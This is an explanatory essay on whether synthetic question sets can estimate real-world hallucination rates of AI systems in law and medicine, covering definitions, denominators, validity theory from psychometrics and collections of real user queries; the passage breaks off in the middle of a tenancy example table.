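# Can Synthetic Question Sets Estimate Real-World Hallucination Rates in Law and Medicine?

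## What does a hallucination rate count?

A hallucination is a statement by a language model that is false or that the source it cites does not support. A chatbot that gives a patient the wrong maximum dose of a drug has hallucinated, and so has a research tool that cites a real judgment for a rule the court never laid down. To measure how often this happens, researchers and companies ask a model a set of questions, mark the answers and publish the share that fail as the hallucination rate.

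Most hallucination rates cited for law and medicine come from synthetic question sets, meaning questions that experts, templates or other language models produced for a test. A real query is one that someone asked because they wanted the answer, and it comes with any surrounding conversation and documents. Readers often treat a rate from a synthetic set as a forecast of errors on real queries. Whether it can predict those errors depends first on what it counts, which varies even among measures called "hallucination rate".

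### False, or merely unsupported

Two surveys, *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) and *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025), both divide hallucinations into factuality failures, where the text conflicts with the world, and faithfulness failures, where it conflicts with the prompt or documents given to the model. The 2025 taxonomy gives a medical example of unfaithfulness in which an article states that the US Food and Drug Administration approved the first Ebola vaccine in 2019, but the model's summary says the agency rejected it. That summary is also false, but either failure can occur without the other. A faithful summary of a mistaken article is false, and a summary that adds a true fact missing from the article is unfaithful.

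Definitions also differ on whether a correct statement can be a hallucination. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) uses the word only for plausible but false statements. *Loki's Dance of Illusions* (2025), another survey, also counts correct statements that nothing in the model's training data supports, so a lucky guess is a hallucination only under the second definition. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (2025) argues that anyone reporting a hallucination should first state what serves as the truth, which parts of it the model could see, and how to settle conflicts between sources. Such conflicts come up constantly in law, for instance when a legislature amends a statute after the leading judgment on it.

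The faithfulness sense matters most for retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG. A RAG system searches a collection of documents, such as judgments or clinical guidelines, and then has a model write an answer from the results. The search may miss the relevant judgment, or the model may misreport a judgment that the search found. Either way, the answer can still cite a source, and the reader has to open that source to check whether it supports the claim.

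Artificial Analysis, which tests AI models and publishes rankings, measures hallucination in law in both senses. In its legal test, Harvey LAB-AA, models read case documents and write memos, deposition summaries and similar work. The company's *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* describes a hallucination check that looks for contradictions of those documents, content falsely attributed to them, and specific claims about the matter with no basis in the record. The check excludes citations to case law, statutes and doctrine, so a memo that relied on a nonexistent precedent could pass. The company's AA-Omniscience test, which also covers law, gives the model no documents and marks only whether it recalls a fact correctly. Both tests produce a figure for hallucination in law, but a model's result on one tells you little about its result on the other.

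### Where the questions come from

Experts write some question sets by hand, as a Stanford team largely did in its study of commercial legal research tools. This is slow, so it is easier to produce hundreds of questions than thousands.

Templates are a faster way to write questions. *Relational Linearity is a Predictor of Hallucinations* (Lu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) generates 200 questions for each of 15 kinds of fact, all about things that do not exist, such as "Who is the CEO of Dalete Systems?" These questions have no right answer, so the model should decline, and any specific name counts as a hallucination. The design makes marking easy and isolates one failure, making up an answer instead of declining, but it can't show how often a model errs on questions that have answers.

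A language model can also write the questions from documents. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, had OpenAI's GPT-5 draft, filter and revise 6,000 questions from authoritative sources on 42 topics in six domains, law and health among them. Each has one short, exact answer. One of the law questions concerns *Loveless v. Diehl*, a 1963 decision of the Arkansas Supreme Court, and the model must name the county that contained the 79-acre farm in dispute. (It was Faulkner County.)

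Test makers often remove easy questions, no matter who wrote them, because a test that every model passes can't rank models. Jackson and colleagues ran each question against models from many laboratories and used the results to keep the set hard. The current edition, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, went further in October 2026 and removed questions that models had largely mastered. As the company points out, most models' scores fell because the questions had changed, not because any model had got worse. A hallucination rate from such a set therefore depends on both the model and the filtering, and the effects of the two can't be separated using the percentage alone.

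Test makers then mark the answers against a ground truth, the reference judgment of what is correct. For thousands of free-text answers, most use an LLM judge, a language model that marks another model's answers. The judge for AA-Omniscience sorts each answer into one of four classes. If the reference answer is 24.8, "24.8" is correct, "25" is partially correct, "28.0" is incorrect, and "I'm not certain" counts as not attempted. This last class is for abstentions, responses in which the model declines to answer or says it does not know. The rules for borderline answers are debatable. An answer that gives a software version as "1.5" when the reference is "1.5.0" is marked incorrect, and one that says the model does not know but includes the right name among two guesses is marked as an abstention.

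### The rate people want

Suppose a law firm wants to know how often an assistant will get something wrong in its own work. Its lawyers ask many types of question, some often and some rarely, and the assistant handles some types better than others. The real rate is the average of the error rates, weighted by use:

$$R = \sum_t w_t \, e_t$$

Here $t$ indexes the types of question, $w_t$ is the share of real use that falls in type $t$, and $e_t$ is the share of answers to real queries of that type that contain an error. The weights $w_t$ make up the query distribution. A test produces a sum of the same form, $T = \sum_t v_t \, d_t$, where $v_t$ is the share of the test that falls in type $t$ and $d_t$ is the error rate the markers recorded for that type. $T$ can differ from $R$ because $v_t$ differs from $w_t$, because $d_t$ differs from $e_t$, or both.

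Suppose 90% of the firm's questions are routine, with errors in 2% of answers, and 10% concern obscure case law, with errors in 40%. Then $R$ is 1.8% plus 4%, or 5.8%. A test with equal numbers of routine and obscure questions would give 21%, more than three times $R$, even if every question were realistic and every answer were graded correctly.

Lu and colleagues offer limited evidence that type matters this much in practice. The four models they tested invented answers at very different rates across 15 kinds of fact. The rate was higher for kinds of fact where a simple linear formula more accurately mapped the model's internal representation of a subject to that of its answer, with correlations between 0.58 and 0.84. The formula works better for the constellation a star belongs to than for the chief executive of a company. A test with a larger share of questions about stars would therefore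 probably produce a higher overall rate for the same models.

Even when a test has the right mix of question types, its questions can be worded differently from real ones. A test question about a limitation period names the jurisdiction, the kind of claim and the date of the injury, while a client's email may mention only the injury. If missing details raised the error rate on the firm's routine questions from 2% to 6%, $R$ would rise to 9.4%, but the increase would not show up in a test whose questions included all the details. In this example, the detailed wording lowers the test's estimate and the surplus of obscure questions raises it, so the estimate can be close to the true rate by accident.

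Marking is the remaining source of error, and it does the most damage when real errors are rare. If the true rate is 5.8%, as in the earlier example, and the marker misses a quarter of the errors and wrongly flags 3% of the sound answers, the recorded rate is 7.2%. That is close to the true rate, but nearly two in five of the flagged answers are sound, so anyone who studies them to learn where the system fails will draw many false conclusions.

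### Answers or claims

An answer-level rate is the share of answers that contain at least one hallucination. A claim-level rate is the share of individual factual claims that are hallucinated. The same output can produce very different numbers on the two scales. If an answer makes 20 claims and each has a 1% chance of being wrong, independently of the others, the chance that at least one is wrong is

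$$1 - 0.99^{20} \approx 0.18$$

so a system with a 1% claim-level rate has an 18% answer-level rate. With 5 claims per answer the figure is about 5%, and with 50 it is about 39%. A model that writes longer answers will look worse on the answer-level scale even if each sentence is exactly as reliable.

Independence is a strong assumption, because one misread judgment can make every claim that depends on it wrong. If every answer is either all wrong or all right, a 1% claim-level rate means that 1% of answers contain an error. If no answer contains more than one error, the figure is 20%. Converting a claim-level rate into an answer-level rate therefore requires knowing how errors cluster.

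Harvey LAB-AA counts hallucinations in both ways. For its headline figure, Artificial Analysis gives a task zero if the work contains a single material hallucination, however well the rest of it scored. It separately reports the average number of material and minor hallucinations per task. Runs that the model abandoned score zero in the headline figure but are left out of the average, so the two numbers cover slightly different sets of tasks.

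### Divided by what?

The choice of denominator can affect a hallucination rate as much as the choice of unit. In 2025, OpenAI compared two of its own models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. The older model, o4-mini, answered 24% of the questions correctly and 75% wrongly, and abstained on 1%. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini answered 22% correctly and 26% wrongly, and abstained on 52%. A table of accuracy alone would put o4-mini slightly ahead, though it made almost three times as many errors. OpenAI argued that ranking models by accuracy rewards guessing, since an abstention earns nothing and a guess might be right.

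Those percentages are history. Both models are old, and OpenAI wrote at the time that some systems already came close to 100% on simple tests of this sort. The arithmetic is still useful, because the same counts yield three different "hallucination rates":

| Wrong answers as a share of | gpt-5-thinking-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| all questions | 26% | 75% |
| questions the model attempted | 54% | 76% |
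| questions the model did not get right | 33% | 99% |

AA-Omniscience uses the last of these. With $i$ for incorrect answers, $p$ for partially correct ones and $a$ for abstentions, Artificial Analysis defines

$$\text{hallucination rate} = \frac{i}{i + p + a}$$

and correct answers do not enter at all. The ratio is a reasonable measure of how often a model gives a wrong answer when it should have admitted that it didn't know. It is a poor guide to how often a user will meet a wrong answer. In the 2025 results GPT-5, at its high reasoning setting, had an accuracy of 39% and a hallucination rate of 81%. The two add up to 120, which ought to warn anyone off reading both as shares of the same total. Since the 81% applies only to the 61% of questions that GPT-5 did not get right, it was wrong on about 49% of the whole set.

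The choice of denominator can also reverse a ranking. On the first version of the test, Claude 4.5 Haiku, a small 2025 model from Anthropic, had an accuracy of 16% and a hallucination rate of 26%. For Anthropic's much stronger Claude Fable 5.1, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported an accuracy of 67.2% and a hallucination rate of 72.6%. By the published rate, Fable hallucinates nearly three times as much as Haiku. As a share of all questions, the two are almost level, at roughly 22% for Haiku and 24% for Fable. If you count only right and wrong answers, Haiku was wrong about 58% of the time and Fable about 26%.

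At the start of November 2026, on v1.1, Google's Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest hallucination rate, 4%. Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, 68%, and a net score of 46. The net score is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of incorrect ones, so Fable 5.1 was wrong on about 22% of the questions. Gemini 4 Carbon had the highest net score, 54, and a hallucination rate of 11%. Those two figures imply that it got about 59% of the questions right and just under 5% wrong. All of these results are for models working from memory, without search or documents, on questions that their makers selected to be hard.

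Much of the change in this measure comes from abstention. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra ties leadership with Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) reports that the rate fell from 92% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra, while accuracy rose by only four points. Most of the fall must therefore come from questions on which the newer model abstained instead of giving a wrong answer. That is an improvement for users, but readiness to abstain also depends on instructions, and the AA-Omniscience prompt states that admitting ignorance is better than getting the answer wrong. Lu and colleagues found that changes to the prompt shifted their absolute rates, and they caution against applying those rates to other prompts or domains. A commercial legal or medical product has its own instructions, which may encourage the model to be helpful rather than to hold back.

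### What readers do with one percentage

People who quote a hallucination rate often drop these qualifications. Jackson and colleagues warned against assuming that their sorting of models by reliability would hold for other scenarios or for questions of different difficulty. Voronoi, a data graphics site, nonetheless presented Artificial Analysis's figures as "what users encounter in real-world deployments rather than theoretical benchmarks", although the figures come from a benchmark. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 costs well below Fable 5* said that a 50% rate for Opus 5 raised questions about its reliability in high-stakes applications. That 50% is a share of only the questions the model failed to answer correctly, on a test built to make it fail, though it may well still raise those questions about reliability. Some rates do come from real traffic, including OpenAI's own for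 ChatGPT conversations, but readers are far more likely to see test scores.

The harm this confusion does depends on what the reader has to decide. A judge deciding whether a lawyer should have checked a citation needs to know only that these systems sometimes invent cases, and one verified example is enough to show that. A buyer choosing between two research tools mainly needs to know which has the lower rate, and a synthetic set might rank them correctly while getting both rates wrong. A hospital needs an accurate rate to decide how many pharmacists should check the answers. If its staff ask an assistant 10,000 questions a month, the 5.8% and 21% in the law firm's example would mean 580 or 2,100 faulty answers.

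A regulator who wants to cap the error rate also needs to know the level, and must define the unit and the denominator before writing the rule. Otherwise a vendor can comply by making answers shorter or by declining more questions. In September 2026, MiniCPM5-1B, a very small system, was the only model on the first version of Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* that would have met a 5% ceiling on the hallucination rate. It scored 1% because it almost never gave a wrong answer when it couldn't give the right one.

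## What would make a synthetic rate a valid estimate of the real one?

The 1% score for MiniCPM5-1B is good evidence that the model rarely guesses at short factual questions, but it is nearly worthless for predicting errors in a law firm's work. The same score can support one conclusion and not another, so asking whether the test itself is valid makes little sense.

Psychologists came to this view in the 1950s, when they had to justify tests of anxiety and other traits that nobody can observe directly. Cronbach and Meehl wrote in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (1955) that "one does not validate a test, but only a principle for making inferences." Messick likewise argued in *Validity of Psychological Assessment* (1995) that validity concerns the meaning of the scores and the actions people base on them. He had argued in *Validity of Test Interpretation and Use* (1990) that validity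 is a matter of degree and that new findings can raise or lower it. A vendor who advertises a "validated" set of legal questions therefore leaves out the important part, which is what a buyer may conclude from a score on it.

### Three claims of rising strength

The judge, the buyer and the hospital in the earlier examples need progressively stronger claims. The judge needs an existence claim, that a system sometimes fails in a certain way. The buyer needs a ranking claim, that system A fails more often than system B. The hospital needs a level claim, that a system fails x% of the time in real use.

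One verified failure is enough to show that a system can hallucinate, however unusual the question, provided that the tester ran the system as users get it and someone checked the answer against the source. But if the tester needed a page of contrived instructions to get an invented judgment, lawyers may never encounter that failure.

For a ranking claim, both systems have to answer the same kinds of question under the same conditions, with the same marking. The mix of questions can be wrong. In the notation used earlier for the real rate, the difference between the two systems is

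$$R_A - R_B = \sum_t w_t \,(e_{A,t} - e_{B,t})$$

If A has the higher error rate on every type of question, every bracket is positive and A is worse whatever the weights are. The weights matter only when each system is better at something. Take the firm whose questions are 90% routine and 10% about obscure case law, and suppose it is choosing between these two systems:

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
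| Errors on routine questions | 2% | 5% |
| Errors on obscure questions | 40% | 20% |
| Test with equal numbers of each | 21% | 12.5% |
| The firm's own mix | 5.8% | 6.5% |

B looks much safer on the test, but the firm would see slightly fewer errors with A. A tester can spot this danger by publishing the error rate for each type of question, without knowing anything about the firm.

Random variation between samples is a separate problem. A tester who gave each system its own random sample of the firm's questions would need about 9,000 questions per system to tell a rate of 5.8% from one of 6.5%.

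An estimate of a system's real hallucination rate depends on the mix of questions, unless the system fails equally often on every type. If obscure questions rose from 10% to 20% of the firm's work, A's real rate would go from 5.8% to 9.6%, even if its rate on each type of question stayed the same. The tester must therefore either draw the questions from real queries in their real proportions or learn those proportions some other way and apply them. The questions within each type must also be as hard as the real ones. Finally, the marking must be accurate, because a marker who is equally harsh on both systems can still rank them correctly but will get their rates wrong.

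### Five kinds of validity

Psychologists call the simplest kind of evidence for such claims content validity. Cronbach and Meehl describe it as showing that the test items are a sample of a universe the investigator cares about, normally by defining the universe and then sampling from it systematically. Suppose a hospital wants to know how often an AI assistant misleads its pharmacists. The universe could be every question they typed into it in March, and a random 500 of those would have content validity for that month. If 5.8% of the answers were wrong, the margin of error would be about two percentage points either way. Five hundred questions about overdoses, written by toxicologists, would lack content validity for this purpose however good they were. Messick calls this problem construct underrepresentation, meaning that the test is too narrow for the conclusions people draw from it.

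A test has criterion validity if its scores agree with an independently measured outcome. The hospital could run a synthetic question set on several assistants and then have pharmacists audit a random sample of each assistant's answers at work. If the assistants that did worst on the test also did worst at work, the test would have criterion validity, even if its questions looked nothing like a pharmacist's. Cronbach and Meehl give the example of an employer who doesn't care whether a worker can manipulate blocks but finds that a block test predicts something the employer does care about.

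Researchers usually express this agreement as a correlation, which can't establish the real error rate. If three assistants made errors in 12%, 24% and 36% of test answers but 2%, 4% and 6% of answers at work, the correlation would be perfect, yet every test rate would be six times too high. A buyer could safely use the test results to choose between the assistants. But a hospital deciding how many pharmacists should check answers would need to divide the test rates by six, and it could learn that factor only from an audit of answers at work.

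The audit can also be wrong. Cronbach and Meehl imagine checking a test of "compulsive rigidity" against a psychiatrist's ratings, then learning that the psychiatrist rated one easygoing patient as rigid partly because he had straightened a desk blotter. Those ratings are no more valid than the test. If a pharmacist skims an assistant's answers and flags whatever sounds off, those flags are not much more valid than the psychiatrist's ratings.

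Convergent validity means that different ways of measuring the same thing agree. Suppose a test counts how often models invent court judgments when answering short questions, and lawyers count how often the same models invent them in long memos. If the models that invent more in one setting also invent more in the other, both counts probably reflect the same weakness. Discriminant validity means that a score does not simply track something other than what it is meant to measure. If the short-question score mostly tracked answer length or how readily the model abstains, it would be a poor measure of invention. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) applies both ideas to 56 AI benchmarks.

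How strict to be about discriminant validity is debatable. *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks* (2026) holds that scores for one capability should be uncorrelated with scores for theoretically distinct capabilities. This is hard to achieve with language models, because larger ones tend to do better at nearly everything. In *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, Kearns (2025) requires only that measures of the same thing correlate more with each other than with measures of other things, a weaker condition that a hallucination test might meet.

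Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures what people say it measures. Messick treats all other evidence of validity as part of it. For hallucination, the construct might be a model's tendency to make things up. A test that requires citations in an exact format and counts every punctuation error as an invented case would overstate this tendency. Messick calls this construct-irrelevant difficulty. The opposite fault, construct-irrelevant easiness, occurs when the question reveals the answer, and he warns that "authentic" simulations are prone to both. For example, a realistic patient history that mentions only the one relevant laboratory result makes the question easier, because the model doesn't have to work out which result matters.

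The real rate in a hospital or law firm is a frequency that somebody could in principle count, not a hidden trait of this sort, and this changes what belongs in the test. Messick points out that a heavy reading load spoils a test of subject knowledge, but not if the aim is only to predict performance in a job that needs reading too. Similarly, a researcher who wants to know whether a model makes up sources should tidy a confusing email from a client, so that misreadings don't affect the result. A firm that wants to forecast errors should leave the email as it is, because a test that isolates hallucination can predict the real rate less accurately.

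### The trouble with "ecological validity"

People who doubt that test scores carry over to everyday use often say that the test lacks ecological validity, but Egon Brunswik, the psychologist who coined the term, originally used it for the correlation between a cue and the state of the world it indicates. Holleman, Hooge and colleagues (2020), in *The Reality of “Real-Life” Neuroscience*, give the example of guessing a stranger's age. The guesser can't observe age directly, so has to rely on hair colour, skin, posture and clothes. The ecological validity of hair colour is how strongly it correlates with age.

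A lawyer reading an AI answer also relies on cues, and may take a citation as a sign that the answer is right. In Brunswik's sense, the ecological validity of the citation is how well its presence predicts a correct answer among the answers the lawyer sees. A hallucination score can be a cue too, and its ecological validity would then be its correlation with the error rate in actual use. This is very close to what later writers call criterion validity.

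Brunswik criticised laboratory experiments because they often gave cues a reliability that they lack elsewhere. In the rat experiments of his day, food might always be behind the black door. Synthetic question sets can have the same flaw. In the templates of Lu and colleagues, an unfamiliar name always means that the model should decline, so a model that declined everything would get a perfect score. Outside the test, an unfamiliar name may well belong to a real company. Brunswik's remedy was representative design, which means defining the situations you want to draw conclusions about and then sampling from them. Without that, he wrote, there is little basis for telling whether an experiment is typical or a rare exception.

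Later psychologists merged the two ideas, and "ecological validity" came to mean that an experiment resembles real life, though usage varies. Neuropsychologists commonly use the term for how well a patient's test results predict everyday behaviour, according to *Utilizing Technology to Enhance the Ecological Validity of Cognitive and Functional Assessments*, a review of testing in schizophrenia. They treat resemblance, or "verisimilitude", as one dimension of ecological validity, which they assess by judgment rather than data.

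In a longer critique, *The 'Real-World Approach' and Its Problems* (2020), Holleman and the same co-authors object that researchers who call for more ecological validity seldom define the "real world" that experiments are supposed to resemble. Edward Thorndike made a similar complaint at the end of the 19th century. He had timed hungry cats as they learned to escape from puzzle boxes, and a critic named Mills objected that cats in small enclosures can't be expected to act naturally. Thorndike replied that Mills had called the situations unnatural without naming anything concretely wrong with them. Holleman and colleagues suggest studying attention in specific, named settings, such as "cake-baking attention" or "garage-sale attention", before generalising about attention in the real world.

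They were writing about experiments on people, but a vendor who promises results on "real-world legal questions" leaves the same gap. A tester could sample the questions that junior associates in a housing practice typed last quarter, but couldn't sample "real-world legal questions". The objection matters most for level claims, which need a defined population of queries, and less for someone who only wants to show that a failure exists. Realism is still worth having when nobody can sample the real queries, for example because they are confidential, since a question that reads like a client's email is more likely to be as hard as one. From here on, ecological validity has its later meaning, the degree to which test conditions resemble the conditions the conclusion is about. Anyone who invokes it has to say what those conditions are.

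How closely synthetic questions resemble real ones does not determine how well they estimate the real error rate. Suppose a clinic's AI assistant is tested on 300 realistic messages, complete with typos and missing details, from worried parents whose children have swallowed medicine. If the clinic's patients mostly ask about repeat prescriptions and test results, the test reveals very little about the assistant's overall error rate. Now suppose the test is a quiz that asks for the maximum daily dose of 200 common drugs, in a style no patient would use. If most of the assistant's errors at the clinic come from the same gaps in its knowledge of doses, the quiz could predict them well. Confirming that would require comparing the quiz results with the assistant's errors in real use.

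### How benchmark makers justify their tests

Test makers rarely offer that kind of comparison. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) surveyed their practices by reviewing 445 papers that introduced a benchmark for language models. These were selected from 46,114 papers published up to 2024 at six leading conferences in machine learning and language processing. A team of 29 experts answered a fixed list of questions about each benchmark paper.

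Of the papers, 78.2% defined what they were measuring, although the reviewers judged nearly half of those definitions to be contested. "Hallucination" would presumably be among the contested ones. Sampling was weaker, with only 17.1% of the benchmarks using random sampling for any of their items and 7.0% relying on it alone. Some 55.2% used at least some targeted sampling, in which the makers map out a space of tasks and deliberately pick items from it. That can be enough for a ranking claim, because it can cover every type of question, but it doesn't show how common each type is. At least 27% took some items from whatever source was convenient. Bean and colleagues illustrate the risk with AIME, a mathematics exam that students sit without a calculator. The numbers in it are chosen to make the arithmetic easy, so a model's score won't predict how well it handles larger numbers.

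Uncertainty estimates or statistical tests were used to compare results in 16.0% of the papers. In the rest, readers can't easily tell whether a gap of a point or two between models reflects a real difference. Of all the papers, 53.4% offered some evidence that the benchmark measured what its makers claimed, and 31.2% compared it with a more realistic setting.

These percentages are less precise than their decimals suggest. Most papers had one main reviewer, and where two people reviewed the same paper, their agreement was only moderate (0.52, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect). The survey also excludes tests that companies publish themselves and may miss those in specialist venues, and these two groups include much of the testing in law and medicine. The survey is decent evidence that academic benchmark makers seldom sampled in a way that would support a claim about the level of a real-world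 rate, but it doesn't show whether any particular legal or medical test did better.

Kearns, the second author of that survey, has also tried to put numbers on construct validity. The thesis responds to a series of papers urging AI researchers to take the idea seriously, including one by Alaa and colleagues on medical benchmarks. It begins with a standard model from psychology,

$$x = Lf + e$$

where $x$ is a model's scores on many tests, $f$ is a short list of hidden capabilities, $L$ records how strongly each score depends on each capability, and $e$ is error, including the quirks of individual tests. Kearns's addition is to let the size of the language model influence the hidden capabilities. Without this, the supposed capabilities may be little more than size under another name.

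Kearns fitted several versions to the results of 4,395 openly available models on 19 sets of reasoning puzzles from a benchmark called BIG-Bench Hard. In the plain version, one capability explained 72% of the scores' shared variance, and it tracked model size. In the version that allowed for size and for a curved relation between capability and score, the two largest capabilities explained 41% and 36%. Kearns then held out each set in turn and predicted the best models' scores on it. The new method had an average squared error of 1.16, compared with 1.47 for an existing method, and it was more accurate on 12 of the 19 sets.

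Kearns describes this as outperforming the existing method, but the difference is far from statistically significant (p = 0.637), and about 70% of the gap between the two averages comes from a single set of puzzles about the order of events. The evidence of better prediction is therefore weak. The more convincing result is that a factor that looks like a general ability can largely reflect model size. Researchers who find that several hallucination tests agree should check whether model size explains the agreement.

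The method can show whether test scores correlate with one another and whether they predict scores on other tests, but not whether they predict errors in real use, because the data include no such errors. Kearns also concedes that the puzzles are contrived. They are all multiple choice, and the scoring takes whichever option the model rates as most probable. The model therefore can't abstain, which alone makes the puzzles a poor guide to hallucination. To apply the approach to law or medicine, researchers would need to add at least one column of errors counted in actual legal or medical work.

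### In defence of unrepresentative tests

Representative sampling is a poor way to find rare but dangerous errors. Suppose an assistant recommends a fatal dose once in every 10,000 answers. A random sample of 1,000 real queries would have only about a 10% chance of producing at least one such answer, and a hospital would need about 30,000 queries for a 95% chance. It would do far better to write a few hundred deliberately unrepresentative questions about cases where dosing errors are more likely, such as infants, failing kidneys and drugs with similar names.

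Deliberate tests are also better at showing what triggers a failure, because real queries rarely come in matched pairs that differ in only one detail. Bean and colleagues recommend including items that probe known weaknesses, such as the same question in several phrasings. A tester can also add a reference to a nonexistent statute to a sound legal question and see whether the model corrects the mistake or builds on it.

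Results from public synthetic question sets are also easier to reproduce. A hospital can't publish its patients' messages, but anyone can rerun a public set of synthetic questions on a new model or dispute the marking. Kearns could compare thousands of models because a public leaderboard had run them all on the same tests with the same code. This advantage fades over time, since published questions end up in training data and developers tune their models to popular tests.

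Stress tests of this kind are the best evidence for existence claims. They can also support a ranking claim about the hazard they were built around, such as which of two assistants is more likely to get an infant's dose wrong. By themselves, they don't show how often failures occur in real use. Suppose an assistant fails 30% of the trap questions. If the hospital's records of real queries show that one in 1,000 is of this kind and equally difficult, the hospital could expect failures of this kind in 0.03% of all answers, or three a month if staff ask 10,000 questions a month. It could also try deployment simulation, in which a new model writes the next reply in real past conversations.

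## How do the questions people ask differ from those written for tests?

A hospital that keeps its AI assistant's logs can count how often each kind of question comes up and read how staff worded it. Outside researchers rarely can, because people's questions about their health and legal troubles are private. These researchers rely on a few collections of questions, each with its own gaps.

### Where the real queries come from

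Two collections cover legal questions. For *Legal Guidance in the Wild*, Mohseni and Spanakis (2026) started from WildChat-1M, a public set of about a million conversations that people had with ChatGPT through a free service after agreeing to their release. A language model picked out the English conversations that might involve law, and Mohseni and Spanakis added an equal number of others, for a total of 2,122. A second model judged that 972 of these sought practical or personal legal guidance. Two reviewers then checked 200 conversations and settled on 84 such requests, compared with the model's 88. They saw the model's labels first, which may have biased them towards agreeing. The sample can be used to study what legal questions look like, but not how common they are in WildChat, because half of it was deliberately chosen as likely to involve law.

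*LLMs & Legal Aid* (Kuk and Harasta, 2025) analysed 3,847 queries that 1,252 people sent between May and July 2023 to a GPT-4 assistant run by Frank Bold, a Czech legal group. Users had to register with a name and email address. The site listed the areas of law it handled best, so the queries probably lean towards those areas.

For medicine, Paruchuri, Aziz and colleagues (2025), in *What's Up, Doc?*, extracted about 11,000 health conversations from WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M, a similar set from a site where people try out language models. They kept only English conversations and used a model to remove school essays, fiction and quiz questions. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella (2026), in *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?*, paid people in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan for their entire ChatGPT histories. Of the 202,590 conversations they received, 15,555 were about health. The participants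 were online crowdworkers, and those in India and Pakistan were disproportionately young and male.

In a much larger study, *How people use Copilot for Health*, Costa-Gomes, Tolmachev and colleagues (2026) classified over 500,000 health conversations that people around the world had with Microsoft's Copilot chatbot in January 2026. To protect privacy, they analysed short model-written summaries, not the users' own words. A tester can therefore use the study to estimate what share of questions concern symptoms (the weight $w_t$ in the earlier formula), but not to learn how people describe them.

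### What people want to know

The mix of questions varies a good deal between collections. Of the 1,367 conversations with any legal content in Mohseni and Spanakis's sample, 52% mainly asked about the user's own rights and options, such as whether a landlord could evict them, and another 21% asked for an explanation of the law. In the Czech service, about 65% of queries sought information about the law and 35% sought advice on what to do. Part of this gap may not be real, because the two studies' categories don't match exactly and Kuk and Harasta never checked their model's labels against human ones. The Czech service's design may also explain some of the difference, since it had a single box for a single question, much like a search engine, and some users typed only "rent" or "divorce".

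About 71% of the 3,847 Czech queries set no limits on the form of the answer, and 30% included facts about the user's situation. Only 129 resembled a visit to a lawyer, where the user gave facts, asked for advice and left the form of the answer open.

Health questions vary in the same way. Costa-Gomes and colleagues put about 41% of Copilot conversations under general health information and 19% under two personal categories, the user's symptoms and the care of a condition. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella used the same categories, and the two personal ones made up about 30% of their health conversations. Suppose an assistant makes errors in 10% of answers to personal questions and 2% of the rest. Its overall error rate would be about 3.5% with Copilot's mix and 4.4% with the donors' mix.

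Test makers often choose their mix of questions for reasons other than matching what people ask. *Large language models provide unsafe answers to patient-posed medical questions* (2025) uses 222 questions that ask for advice, such as how to treat acne in pregnancy, and leaves out questions that only seek knowledge, because bad advice is more dangerous. At least 91 of the 222 come from lists of common web searches, so the wording is fairly natural, but the proportions reflect the researchers' safety concerns.

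### Writing a question backwards from a case

Zhao, Taranukhin and colleagues (2026) built *CanLegalRAGBench* to test RAG systems on realistic questions about Canadian law. Real legal queries were unavailable for privacy reasons, so they made 532 synthetic ones. For each batch, they picked a published court decision and a persona with particular personality traits, such as being more or less agreeable. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash then wrote a question that this person might ask and that the decision could answer. The researchers added a sentence such as "I am in Ontario" at the front to show where the person lived.

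The model also wrote eight variations of each question. Four kept the facts but changed the persona or the focus, so a tenant's question about a landlord who enters without notice could become the landlord's question about whether he may do so. The other four changed a small fact, so that a different precedent might apply. The model wrote half the questions in a batch as a lay person would and half as a legal professional would. A stronger model discarded about 20% as contradictory, nonsensical, too complex or otherwise unsuitable. Law students and a paralegal then wrote the reference answers, taking two to three hours for every eight questions.

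This method gives the researchers questions with a known legal source and an expert's answer, which chat logs lack. It also makes the questions unusual, because each one grew out of a dispute that somebody took to a court or tribunal, and most people with a legal problem never get that far. About 13% of the legal conversations in Mohseni and Spanakis's sample were mainly requests for steps, forms or deadlines, and another 10% were requests to draft a document, which a search of past judgments may do little to help with. The even split between lay people and professionals is also a design choice. Zhao and colleagues warn that scores on their test do not directly indicate real-world performance.

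With the simplest search methods, the systems always ranked relevant documents better when a question was worded like a professional's rather than a layperson's. A model wrote both versions, and a real tenant's message might be even further from the language of a court judgment than the model's lay version.

Real questions from laypeople exist for some other countries. Zhao and colleagues' survey of earlier tests includes 1,108 questions based on what people asked a Belgian nonprofit legal service and 6,914 from Chinese online forums. But people wrote those for human readers, and may phrase their questions differently for a chatbot.

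Some medical tests draw on actual chatbot use. The question templates in *Evaluating the Utility of Personal Health Records in Personalized Health AI* (2026) follow common patterns in health conversations with Google's Gemini app. A model filled them in from patients' records and rejected any that didn't fit the record, such as a question about recovering from an illness that had ended years earlier. It then dropped questions it rated as unlikely to come from a real user. The themes are therefore realistic, but the model filtered the questions for plausibility, and real patients also ask implausible ones.

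Filters for clarity can also screen out some of the questions real people ask. The instructions for one filter in *LexAgentHallu* (2026), a test of legal AI agents, describe ordinary users' questions as full of typos, missing subjects and confused regional details. The filter gives its lowest mark to a question missing so much information that nobody can tell what the user wants. That makes sense for a test that needs one correct answer, but a chatbot still has to reply to such messages.

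### One tenancy problem in two versions

A test item about a landlord who enters without notice might read: "I am in Ontario and rent a self-contained apartment. Nobody has given notice to end the tenancy. On Tuesday at 2 p.m. my landlord came in to check the condition of the windows without telling me beforehand. There was no emergency and I had not agreed to it. Was this lawful?" The answer is no, because Ontario's Residential Tenancies Act requires at least 24 hours' written notice for such an inspection.

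The same tenant might type: "my landlord let himself in while i was at work, is that even legal". This message has lost nearly every fact that made the first answer correct, and any of the following could be true:

| What the tenant may have left out | How it changes the answer |
|---|---|
| A pipe had burst | Entry was lawful without notice, because it was an emergency |
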